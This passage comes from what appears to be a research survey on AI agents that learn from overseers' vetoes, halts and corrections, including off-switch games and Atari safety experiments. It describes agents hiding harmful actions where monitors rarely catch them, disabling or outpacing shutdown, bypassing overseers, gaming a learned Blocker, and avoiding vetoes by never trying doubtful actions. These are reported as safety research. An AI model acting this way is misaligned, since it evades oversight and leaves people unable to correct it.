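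The agent must ask more questions when no candidate matches the overseer exactly. Suppose the best candidate disagrees with the overseer on 10% of cases and the agent wants a disagreement rate within one percentage point of that. Hanneke and Yang show that the number of questions is then at least on the order of 100 times the VC dimension, where 100 is (0.10/0.01)². Learning even a spending limit, which has a VC dimension of 1, would take on the order of 100 questions if the overseer made exceptions in 10% of cases.

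### Counterexamples and pointing

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a learner could ask. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a single case falls under the rule. Under veto-only oversight, an agent can ask only this kind of question, which it does by making a proposal. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a case that the rule gets wrong.

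Counterexamples narrow the candidates quickly because the learner can submit a majority vote, a rule that answers each case the way most of the remaining candidates would. Each counterexample is a case that the majority got wrong, so it rules out at least half of the candidates. A learner with 1,000 candidates therefore never needs more than nine counterexamples. With the time slots it needs only one, because most candidates refuse any given slot. The majority vote is therefore to refuse them all, and the only possible counterexample is the acceptable slot.

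This depends on the learner being able to submit "refuse them all", which is not one of its 1,000 candidates. If it could submit only its candidates, such as "only slot 17 is acceptable", an unhelpful teacher could reply each time that the named slot is not acceptable, and the learner would again need up to 999 replies. Equivalence queries also require an overseer who can find a mistake in a complete rulebook, which is much harder than judging one proposal.

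In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) studied an easier request, the class-conditional query, in which the learner shows an expert a set of cases and asks for one of a particular kind. In their example, an image classifier that needs a picture of a house displays about a hundred thumbnails and asks the expert to point to a house, if there is one. The agent looking for a time slot could show the whole calendar and ask for an acceptable slot, which would take one reply.

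These queries can also find counterexamples to a majority vote. The learner asks the expert to point to an acceptable case among those the majority would refuse, then to an unacceptable one among those it would allow. With a flawless expert, the learner needs exponentially fewer replies than a passive learner. The reduction is much smaller if even the best candidate disagrees with some of the expert's answers. Balcan and Hanneke find that it is about tenfold when the best candidate disagrees on 10% of cases.

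### Comparisons

Comparisons help most when an overseer's judgments follow from a score. Kane and colleagues studied rules that accept a case if the weighted sum of its features passes a threshold. In their example, a person rating restaurants can say whether they liked one restaurant or which of two they liked more.

When cases have two features, a learner that asks only yes-or-no questions may have to ask about all n cases. If it can also ask for comparisons, it needs only on the order of log n questions. Kane and colleagues' method draws 30 cases at random and asks at most 60 questions to learn which are acceptable and which lie closest to the threshold on either side. It then uses simple geometry to infer the answers for other cases. Each round has at least a 50% chance of settling at least half of the remaining cases.

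With three or more features, the worst case is again on the order of n questions. Kane and colleagues recover the saving by assuming either that the cases have short numerical descriptions or that none of them lies extremely close to the threshold. If each case consists of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and an agent that asks only yes-or-no questions may have to ask about all of them. If it can also ask for comparisons, it needs on the order of 20², or 400, questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

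The worst-case proof uses a rule much like the time slot. At most one case is acceptable, and every candidate rule ranks the cases in the same order, so comparisons can't distinguish the candidates. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that weak assumptions about the distribution of cases are enough to avoid this problem. The agent still needs yes-or-no answers, because a ranking doesn't show where the acceptable cases begin.

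### Naming the difference

A useful explanation can name just one feature. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that classifies each new case and cites an earlier case it considers similar. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two cases. When the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and lives in water. Similarly, an overseer might tell a server agent that another team created this folder, unlike the one the agent deleted on Monday.

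Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the cases fall into m groups, that every case in a group has the same answer, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different answers. The learner then makes at most m² mistakes, even if the number of possible features is infinite. Each mistake adds one condition to the learner's description of one group, and the learner never needs more than m descriptions with m conditions each. In one run on 101 animals, sorted into seven classes and described by 21 features, it made 14 mistakes before it learned to classify them. The teacher was a program that picked at random from the features that separated the two animals, so a person might have taught it faster.

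Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that no method can improve on a mistake limit of order m². They also designed a method that tolerates exceptions that don't fit the teacher's groups, such as the platypus. With ten groups and no exceptions, it makes at most 110 mistakes. With five exceptions, the limit rises to 375, provided that no two of them lead the teacher to name the same misleading feature about the same earlier case.

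Explanations can prevent an unlimited number of mistakes that a learner would make with bare answers. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, construct a problem in which each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, one of which decides the answer. A learner that is told only the right answers can keep making mistakes forever if the cases come in an unlucky order. A learner that also gets explanations makes one mistake, because it can keep answering "no" and citing a case that has none of the features until the teacher corrects it by naming the deciding feature. The result assumes that the teacher always names that feature rather than another that happens to differ between the two cases.

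### A theory of replies in words

Each of these theories covers one kind of reply with a fixed format. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) set out a more general theory for replies in ordinary language in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their model, the agent takes an action and gets a reply, but never sees the action's reward. A hypothesis is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the replies the agent would get.

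The agent needs a way to check its hypotheses against each reply, which Xu and colleagues call the hypothesis verifier. The verifier takes an action, the reply to it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the reply and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. A hypothesis that passes may still be false, just as software that passes a test may still have bugs.

Their example is a coin that lands heads 0%, 10% or 50% of the time. If the agent guesses heads and is told "match", the verifier rules out 0% and keeps the other two possibilities. A fuller reply, such as that the coin seems to favour tails, could also count against 50%.

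Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a task is. An agent tries one action after another and gets a reply to each. The next action can still surprise it if two hypotheses both fit all the replies so far but disagree about that action's reward by more than a set tolerance. The dimension is the length of the longest possible series in which every action could still surprise the agent. If it is small, the agent can learn from a few replies how good all the remaining actions are.

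The measure extends the eluder dimension, an older measure for agents that see their rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the new measure is never larger than the eluder dimension if the replies let the verifier distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards, so by this measure, adding words to a verdict can't make a task harder.

### Four steps with ten options each

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to an agent that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with |S| options for each step. Their example is a mathematical solution, but the same count applies to an agent moving a database. The agent must make a backup, stop the service, copy the data and restart, with ten ways to do each step. Only one of the 10,000 complete plans is acceptable.

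| Reply to a complete plan | Transfer eluder dimension, up to constants | For 4 steps with 10 options | Average bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole plan is right | \|S\|^L | 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| Place of the first error | \|S\| × L | 40 | 0.52 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 4 | 3.7 |
| Demonstration of the whole plan | Constant | 1 | 13.3 |

The last column follows from the entropy formula if all 10,000 plans are equally likely at the start.

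With verdicts alone, the agent faces the same problem as with the time slots. Each refusal rules out one plan, but the agent can't tell whether it got three steps right or none. It may get 9,999 refusals before it finds the right plan.

If the overseer also says where the first error is, the agent can work out the plan one step at a time. A reply that the first error is at step 3 confirms steps 1 and 2 and rules out one option for step 3. Each step has at most nine wrong options, so the agent makes at most 36 mistakes. The proof uses the same reasoning. A series of surprising actions can't include more than |S| plans that first go wrong at the same step, because two of those plans would share the same wrong option, and the agent could have predicted the second failure from the reply to the first.

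With corrections, the agent doesn't have to search within each step. Each reply settles one step for good, so the agent needs at most four corrections. A demonstration shows the whole plan at once.

The verdict line assumes that the overseer judges only complete plans. If the agent proposes one step at a time and the overseer approves or refuses each one, vetoes alone show where the error is, and the agent receives at most 36 refusals instead of 9,999. Halting the agent at the first wrong step gives the same information if the overseer reacts at once. Stepwise proposals can therefore move veto-only oversight from the first line of the table to the second, if the overseer can recognise a wrong step without seeing the rest of the plan.

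An agent learning the company server's 20 rules could need more than a million attempts if it submitted complete rulebooks and heard only whether each was entirely right. If the overseer marked every line right or wrong, the agent could learn all 20 rules from one reply. Xu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for strings of zeros and ones.

The table shows only how many replies an agent needs to find one plan, not how much each kind of reply would help with the next database.

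### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also designed HELiX, an algorithm that learns from replies in words. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the replies so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward predicted under any remaining hypothesis. Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret over T actions grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the hypothesis class. The average regret per action therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Reducing the dimension from 10,000 to 40 lowers the bound by a factor of about 16, all else being equal.

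The researchers tested a practical version on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from 2024. In Battleship, which used 20 different maps, the model had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it was told whether it had hit a ship and, if so, what type. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares on a grid without hitting a mine. The researchers scored each move, giving 0.5 points for a hit that did not sink a ship and 0.2 points for a safe square, but never showed the model the scores.

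The baseline prompted the model for one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX prompted it for three hypotheses with an action for each, then had it score every action under every hypothesis. HELiX earned more reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also outperformed a version that didn't check whether the hypotheses agreed on a best action.

HELiX used far more computation than the baseline. In Battleship it used about 2.81 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 4.02 times the baseline's 0.70 million. In Minesweeper it used 2.06 million, 3.73 times the baseline's 0.55 million. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation alone.

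Both methods received the same replies, so the experiment compares two ways of using feedback. It doesn't test whether fuller replies speed up learning as much as the table predicts.

### When the overseer's words mislead

The theory assumes that the verifier can recognise which hypotheses a sentence of feedback contradicts, and that the agent knows how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. Xu and colleagues show that small errors in either ability do limited damage, but the damage recurs with every action. If the verifier is off by an average of Δ, the regret bound grows by a term of order √Δ per action, and further feedback does not remove it.

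The replies must also be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. Random slips don't violate this condition, but habitually giving the wrong reason does. The researchers checked one consequence by hand in ten Battleship games and found that the model's hypotheses included the true one on about 96% of turns. Battleship is a favourable case, though, because the game's replies are always accurate.

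A person's explanations may not be perfect, and Bar Oz and colleagues show how many extra mistakes bad ones can cause. Suppose a learner would make at most ten mistakes with a perfect teacher, but the teacher gives ten bad replies. If the replies are explanations, then for some tasks no learner can be sure of making fewer than 98 mistakes. If they are only right-or-wrong labels, the learner can keep the total to ten plus a number on the order of 20.

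The tasks in that proof are artificial. Bar Oz and colleagues borrowed a technique from cryptography that splits a secret into parts, so that a learner can work out the rule from ten explanations but learns nothing about it from nine. A single wrong label can make the learner collect a whole set of worthless parts. In the animal task, which has m groups, a bad reply causes only on the order of m extra mistakes. Still, a wrong explanation does more harm to a learner that draws large conclusions from each one.

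### Agents that can guess

The table also describes a worst case, in which the agent has no idea which plans are more likely. A language model has learned that people usually make a backup before they copy a database. If it had an 80% chance of picking the right option at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, there would be a 41% chance that its first complete plan was right and needed no vetoes.

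Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a language model often takes the action a reply names as best without working out the reward of every alternative. The transfer eluder dimension can then be infinite even though the agent solves the task after one reply. The dimension therefore can't set a minimum number of questions for every task.

The better an agent guesses, the less it gains from replies fuller than a veto, except on local matters that its training didn't cover. An agent that ranks the right plan 500th receives 499 vetoes before proposing it, while an overseer who corrected the first error in each proposal would need at most four replies.

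## What vetoes cannot reveal

An agent that learns only from vetoes cannot learn some facts about its overseer's values, however many replies it gets. It can learn others only if it takes risks or knows things about the overseer that the vetoes don't show.

### The best of the allowed actions

Suppose the server agent can compress old files, move them to cheaper storage, or delete them. One overseer values these actions at 5, 1 and −2, where doing nothing is worth 0. Another values them at 1, 5 and −2. Both veto deletion every time and allow the other two. The agent can learn from the vetoes never to delete files, but not which of the other two actions its overseer prefers. If it guesses wrong, each clean-up is worth 1 to the overseer instead of 5, and the overseer never vetoes it.

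*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each kind of feedback as a function that turns the overseer's reward function into data. When several reward functions would produce the same data, the overseer's is only partially identifiable, because even infinite data of that kind can't distinguish between them. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour in the task. Vetoes can therefore be enough for an agent that only has to avoid forbidden actions, but not for one that has to pick the best action.

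Vetoes from a flawless overseer show whether each action is better or worse than stopping. Comparisons from the same overseer rank all the actions, but don't show how much better one is than another. Suppose compressing files is worth 5, deleting them is worth −2, and an unreliable tool is equally likely to do either. The tool is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than moving the files if moving is worth 1, and worse if moving is worth 4. Compressing, moving and deleting rank in the same order in both cases, so their ranking doesn't show whether to use the tool or move the files. Skalse and colleagues conclude that flawless comparisons are not enough to find the best behaviour when outcomes are uncertain.

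An overseer who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the overseer vetoes an action worth 5 about 0.7% of the time, an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, and an action worth −2 about 88% of the time. An agent that proposed each action often enough could work out the values from these frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove the equivalent result for comparisons, which leave less ambiguity with Boltzmann errors than with no errors. They warn that this depends on the exact form of the errors. An overseer who presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, regardless of the action, reveals nothing about how much better one allowed action is than another.

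The simplest remedy is to ask for one comparison between compressing and moving. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of feedback together leave less ambiguity than either alone, as long as each provides information that the other can't. Comparisons and vetoes meet this condition, because comparing two actions doesn't show whether either is better than stopping.

Vetoes can also distinguish the two overseers if the value of stopping changes. Suppose a colleague will do the clean-up by hand if the agent doesn't, so stopping is worth 3. The first overseer now vetoes moving and allows compressing, and the second does the opposite. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest collecting feedback in several environments. With vetoes, this works only if the value of stopping sometimes falls between the values of the two actions.

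Even a complete record from one environment may not be enough to predict vetoes in another. Suppose a command tidies the files 90% of the time and corrupts them 10% of the time. One overseer values a tidy result at 2 and a corrupted one at −8, while another values both results at 1. The command is worth 1 on average to both overseers, so both allow it. On an older server, where it corrupts files half the time, it is worth −3 to the first overseer and still 1 to the second, so only the second would allow it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances of each outcome change, a reward function that fits everything from the first environment can give the action any value in the second.

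Demonstrations have the same weakness, because a demonstrator also chooses actions by their average value. The remedy is to let the overseer judge results as well as commands. Only the first overseer would object to a corrupted file.

### Actions the agent never tries

An agent that doesn't propose an action gets no reply about it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem under the name apple tasting. A learner sees one apple after another and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which rarely gets feedback on the messages it blocks because people seldom check them. For an agent under veto-only oversight, proposing an action is like tasting an apple, and a veto means the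 apple was rotten.

Raman and colleagues prove that, if one of the candidate rules is correct, the expected number of mistakes over T decisions can grow in only three ways in the worst case:

- It stays constant if there is a limit to how many vetoes in a row can leave the agent unsure about the next kind of action. If exactly one kind of action is forbidden, for example, the agent can propose everything until its first veto, which is its only mistake.
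- It grows with the square root of T if exactly one kind of action is acceptable and the number of kinds is unlimited.
- It grows in proportion to T if the rule is a spending limit that can be any fraction of a dollar and somebody else chooses the purchases. Each new purchase can fall between the largest one approved so far and the smallest one refused, so earlier replies never settle it.

The square root in the mistake bound comes entirely from the missing feedback on skipped actions. If the overseer also commented on those, an agent looking for the one acceptable kind of action could skip everything until the overseer objected, and would make only one mistake. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method converts such a learner into an apple taster, which gets feedback only on the actions it takes. The converted learner may make up to 2√T mistakes on average over T decisions, or 20 in 100 decisions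 and 200 in 10,000.

An agent often has some choice about what to propose first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the learner all n cases at the start and lets it choose the order. The paper finds four possible rates.

| Mistakes over n decisions | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Constant | A spending limit |
| Growing, but no faster than log n | Known only from a special mathematical construction |
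| About √n | One acceptable kind of action among unlimited kinds |
| Proportional to n | A separate, unrelated rule for every action |

An agent learning a spending limit makes only one mistake if it can start with the smallest purchase and work upwards, but it might be wrong about half the time if it can't choose the order.

The order doesn't help an agent that is looking for one acceptable kind of action. Suppose it faces 100 decisions, ten for each of ten kinds of action, and at most one kind is acceptable. If it tries every kind once, it makes up to ten mistakes. If it tries none, it may miss ten useful actions. Devale and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee an average below 200/31, or about 6.5 mistakes. In their proof, there is a 20/31 chance that one kind is acceptable and an 11/31 chance that none is. An agent that plans to try k kinds before giving up then expects

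(200 + k(10 − k)) / 31

mistakes. Trying none and trying all ten both give 6.5. Giving up after five gives 7.3, because the agent pays for its vetoes and may still miss the acceptable kind.

### Why a cautious agent stops learning

These counts give a veto and a missed opportunity equal weight. An agent that gives vetoes more weight may avoid an acceptable action and never find out that it was wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a kind of action is acceptable. Each acceptable use gains 1 point, and a veto loses 5. Trying the action loses 4.5 points on average from vetoes and gains an average of 0.1 points for every remaining use, so it is worthwhile only if more than 45 uses remain.

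With 40 uses left, the agent doesn't try the action, so it gets no reply and its estimate stays at 10%. Next time there are only 39 uses left. It will never try the action, even if the overseer would have allowed every use. Its record will look excellent, because an agent that avoids doubtful actions gets as few vetoes as one that has learned exactly what the overseer wants.

One remedy is to make the agent keep proposing. Raman and colleagues give an algorithm that weighs several candidate rules but always keeps some minimum probability of proposing the action. With 11 candidates and 100 decisions, this probability is about 11%. The risk is small if the overseer can refuse proposals before the agent acts on them. If the overseer can only halt the agent, each experimental action will already have begun when the overseer steps in.

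The overseer can also review the actions that the agent decided not to propose. In the example with ten kinds, the overseer could resolve the question by pointing to one acceptable action, but that would no longer be veto-only oversight.

### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent can't safely experiment when a mistake can't be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works. The agent in the paper can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was. Its score is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, so later steps can't make up for a disastrous one.

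Both results assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The second result also assumes that the mentor follows a kind of rule that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then ask less and less often, while its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero as T grows. It asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about.

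*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to do its job well. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. With a mentor, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero.

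Learning may still be very slow. The limit on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps averages about 0.03 per step with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. Real situations may need many more than ten.

The mentor's reply is a demonstration. A refusal could replace it if the agent had only two options and had to take one, since vetoing one would identify the other. With 50 options, the agent might need 49 refusals. A halt may come after the irreversible part has already happened.

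### What silence is worth

An agent that proposes an action and gets no veto has to decide how much that silence means. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being bad and the overseer never vetoes a good one. If the overseer catches a share d of the bad actions, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the action is bad after a silence as

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 10% chance of being bad, and the overseer doesn't veto it. If the overseer catches 90% of bad actions, that chance falls to about 1.1%. If the overseer catches only 10%, it falls to about 9.1%. The agent would need 22 silences on the same action from the careless overseer to be as confident as after one from the careful overseer. This assumes the careless overseer takes a fresh look each time. If they can't recognise the problem at all, the agent learns nothing from further silences.

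The veto rate doesn't show how reliably the overseer catches bad proposals. If 10% of proposals are bad and the overseer catches 90% of those, it vetoes 9% of all proposals, and about 1% of the actions that go ahead are bad. The veto rate would also be 9% if 90% of proposals were bad and the overseer caught only 10% of those, but then 89% of the actions that went ahead would be bad.

Repeating proposals can help tell these cases apart. The careful overseer would veto a resubmitted bad action 90% of the time, and the careless one would usually let it through. Resubmitting dangerous actions is dangerous, so it would be safer to plant harmless test proposals that look bad and count how many the overseer vetoes. This only measures how well the overseer notices the planted kind of problem, and they may be worse at noticing others. The agent could also wait for explicit approval, which rules out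 an absent overseer but not one who clicks "allow" without looking.

### The off-switch game

How much an overseer notices also affects whether the agent has a reason to let the overseer decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off.

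Suppose a robot's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational person who knows the plan's value would block it only if it was bad, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.9 on average. The robot gets information from the decision and is assumed to lose nothing by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

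The advantage shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If they catch a share d of bad plans and wrongly block a share f of good ones, waiting is worth

0.9(1 − f) − 0.5(1 − d),

which beats acting at once only if 0.5d is greater than 0.9f. With a person who catches 90% of bad plans, the robot should wait unless they also block at least half of the good ones. With a person who catches 10%, it does better to bypass them once they block more than about 5.6% of the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

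They also derive a general formula for the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, when its belief about the plan's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking a person whose decisions depend on the plan's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

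A robot's incentive to accept a veto disappears as its uncertainty, σ, approaches zero. Learning from vetoes makes the robot more certain, so it has less reason to accept each new one. A completely certain robot should let a person decide only if that person never makes a mistake. Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

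*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing an imperfect person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Other replies question what the robot and the person know, and what the robot is trying to do.

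The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give an example about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that is equally likely to work only on 1.0 or only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. These are the payoffs if the code runs:

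| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on 2.0 and block it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0. So even an agent that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should bypass that person half the time here.

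If the person could see which code the agent had, they would make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the agent could always wait. Telling the person everything would therefore solve the problem, but Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best agent defer less.

Freedman and Gleave showed that the original result holds only if giving feedback is no burden to the human. In the first example, the robot gains 0.5 points by waiting for a perfect overseer instead of acting at once. If the interruption sets the overseer back by more than 0.5 points, the robot should act without waiting.

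*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But this advantage depends on a good model of the person, and the paper suggests that robots should lean towards obedience. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. The second reason applies to any agent that doubts whether its overseer is paying attention.

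### Avoiding halts instead of harm

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes the agent already tries to do what is best for the person, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A simpler approach is to treat halts as penalties. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a job and 0 if the overseer halts it. It can delete a folder the overseer wants to keep, either with a plain command, which the overseer catches 90% of the time, or in the middle of a long script, which the overseer catches 10% of the time. The plain command earns 0.1 points on average and the script earns 0.9, so training on these points favours the script, even though both methods delete the folder.

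The agent could also avoid the penalty by acting faster than the overseer can react, or by disabling the switch. It cannot learn from halts alone that the overseer objects to these methods, because both prevent the overseer from halting it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that replacing the penalty with a second goal, which the agent adopts when somebody presses a button, gives the agent a reason to prevent the press or to cause it, depending on which goal offers more. If finishing the job is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 8, the agent gains by preventing the press, but if shutting down is worth 12, it gains by getting somebody to press the button. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

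One proposed solution is to make the agent indifferent, for example by adding 2 points to the shutdown so that both outcomes are worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents applies a similar idea to learning, treating an interruption as a temporary change forced on the agent's behaviour. "Off-policy" methods can learn about one way of behaving while the agent follows another. If interruptions are not too frequent, certain methods of this kind still find the best behaviour for the reward they were given, as if nobody had interrupted.

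An agent that ignores halts when it learns has no reason to resist them, but it also doesn't learn from them what the overseer wants. If the overseer stops it every Friday because another team needs the server, it will start again the next Friday. It learns the best behaviour for its original reward, even if the halts show that the reward was wrong.

Designers can leave halts out of the agent's reward and have people review each halt before changing the agent's goal. The agent can then benefit from halts without gaining by avoiding them. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes the pressing of the shutdown button. Reviewers still have to work out why a halt happened, which is easier if the overseer wrote down the reason.

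### When the overseer bargains

An overseer who expects another proposal may veto an acceptable action to get a better one. A veto therefore may not mean, as assumed so far, that the overseer prefers stopping to the proposed action. Economists study this behavior as veto bargaining, for example between the US Congress, which proposes bills, and the president, who can veto them.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) analyses a proposer that keeps making offers until the other side accepts one. Suppose an agent's goal is to delete as much of an archive as possible. The overseer would ideally delete either 40% or 60%, and the agent doesn't know which. The overseer likes a result less the further it is from their ideal.

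An overseer who ideally wants 60% of an archive deleted prefers deleting everything, which is 40 points off, to deleting nothing, which is 60 points off. If the agent could make only one proposal, the overseer would accept full deletion. If they expect the agent to offer 80% next, they will veto full deletion and wait. An agent that took this veto at face value would wrongly conclude that the overseer would rather keep the whole archive than delete it all. In some outcomes of the model, the agent compromises so quickly that most overseers get almost exactly what they want.

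The agent can do better with a tactic that Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. It first offers to delete slightly less than 20%. An overseer whose ideal is 40% accepts. One whose ideal is 60% refuses, because they like this offer no better than full deletion a little later. After a refusal, the agent knows that the overseer's ideal is 60%, so it insists on full deletion, and the overseer accepts. This is better for the agent than offering 80%, which both overseers would accept, only if it is more than about 75% sure at the start that the overseer's ideal is 60%.

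In this case, the overseer vetoes a small deletion because they want to delete more. An agent that assumed they wanted to delete less would propose an even smaller deletion.

The model assumes that the agent has its own aims, that both sides are patient, and that each understands the other's strategy. Few people who click "deny" on a coding agent's command are likely to plan this carefully, but some may deny a tolerable plan just to see what the agent proposes next. If the agent treated every veto as final, the overseer would have no reason to veto a plan they preferred to nothing, but they would also lose the chance of a better one. A correction avoids this trade-off if the agent will follow it, because the overseer can change the figure to 60% themselves.

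## Experiments with stop signals alone

Several groups have trained agents whose only human feedback was a stop signal or a verdict of safe or unsafe. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and used video games, simulated robots and small vehicles. The agents usually learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect more. In most of the experiments, the agent also got a reward for the task, so it only had to learn from the stops what to avoid.

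### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a game without ever causing a catastrophe. The researchers defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked any action about to cause the catastrophe. The agent got a penalty for each blocked action, in addition to its ordinary game score. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

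Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame with the Blocker.

Saunders and colleagues worked out the cost in human time as

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per block × 120 blocks, or about 4.4 hours. Because only one frame in 166 led to a block, the entropy ceiling limited the information the Blocker got from each decision to at most 0.053 bits. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames, and the ceiling dropped to 0.00018 bits. Starting with such an agent, the researchers would have needed 110 days of continuous work to collect 120 blocks. Saunders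 and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

The first Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. The Blocker detected the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Few training frames can have looked like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They also suggest having the person explain what caused each catastrophe, so that a Blocker could learn a more robust rule from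 fewer examples.

The agents learned less reliably than the Blocker did. In a comparison condition, an agent still received penalties after the first phase but was no longer blocked, and it never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the probability that a trained agent would choose a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at catastrophic actions fell only when the researchers switched learning off, which suggests that the agent was forgetting the penalties as it continued to train. An agent may therefore need the same veto again long after it seems to have learned the lesson.

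### Driving until somebody intervenes

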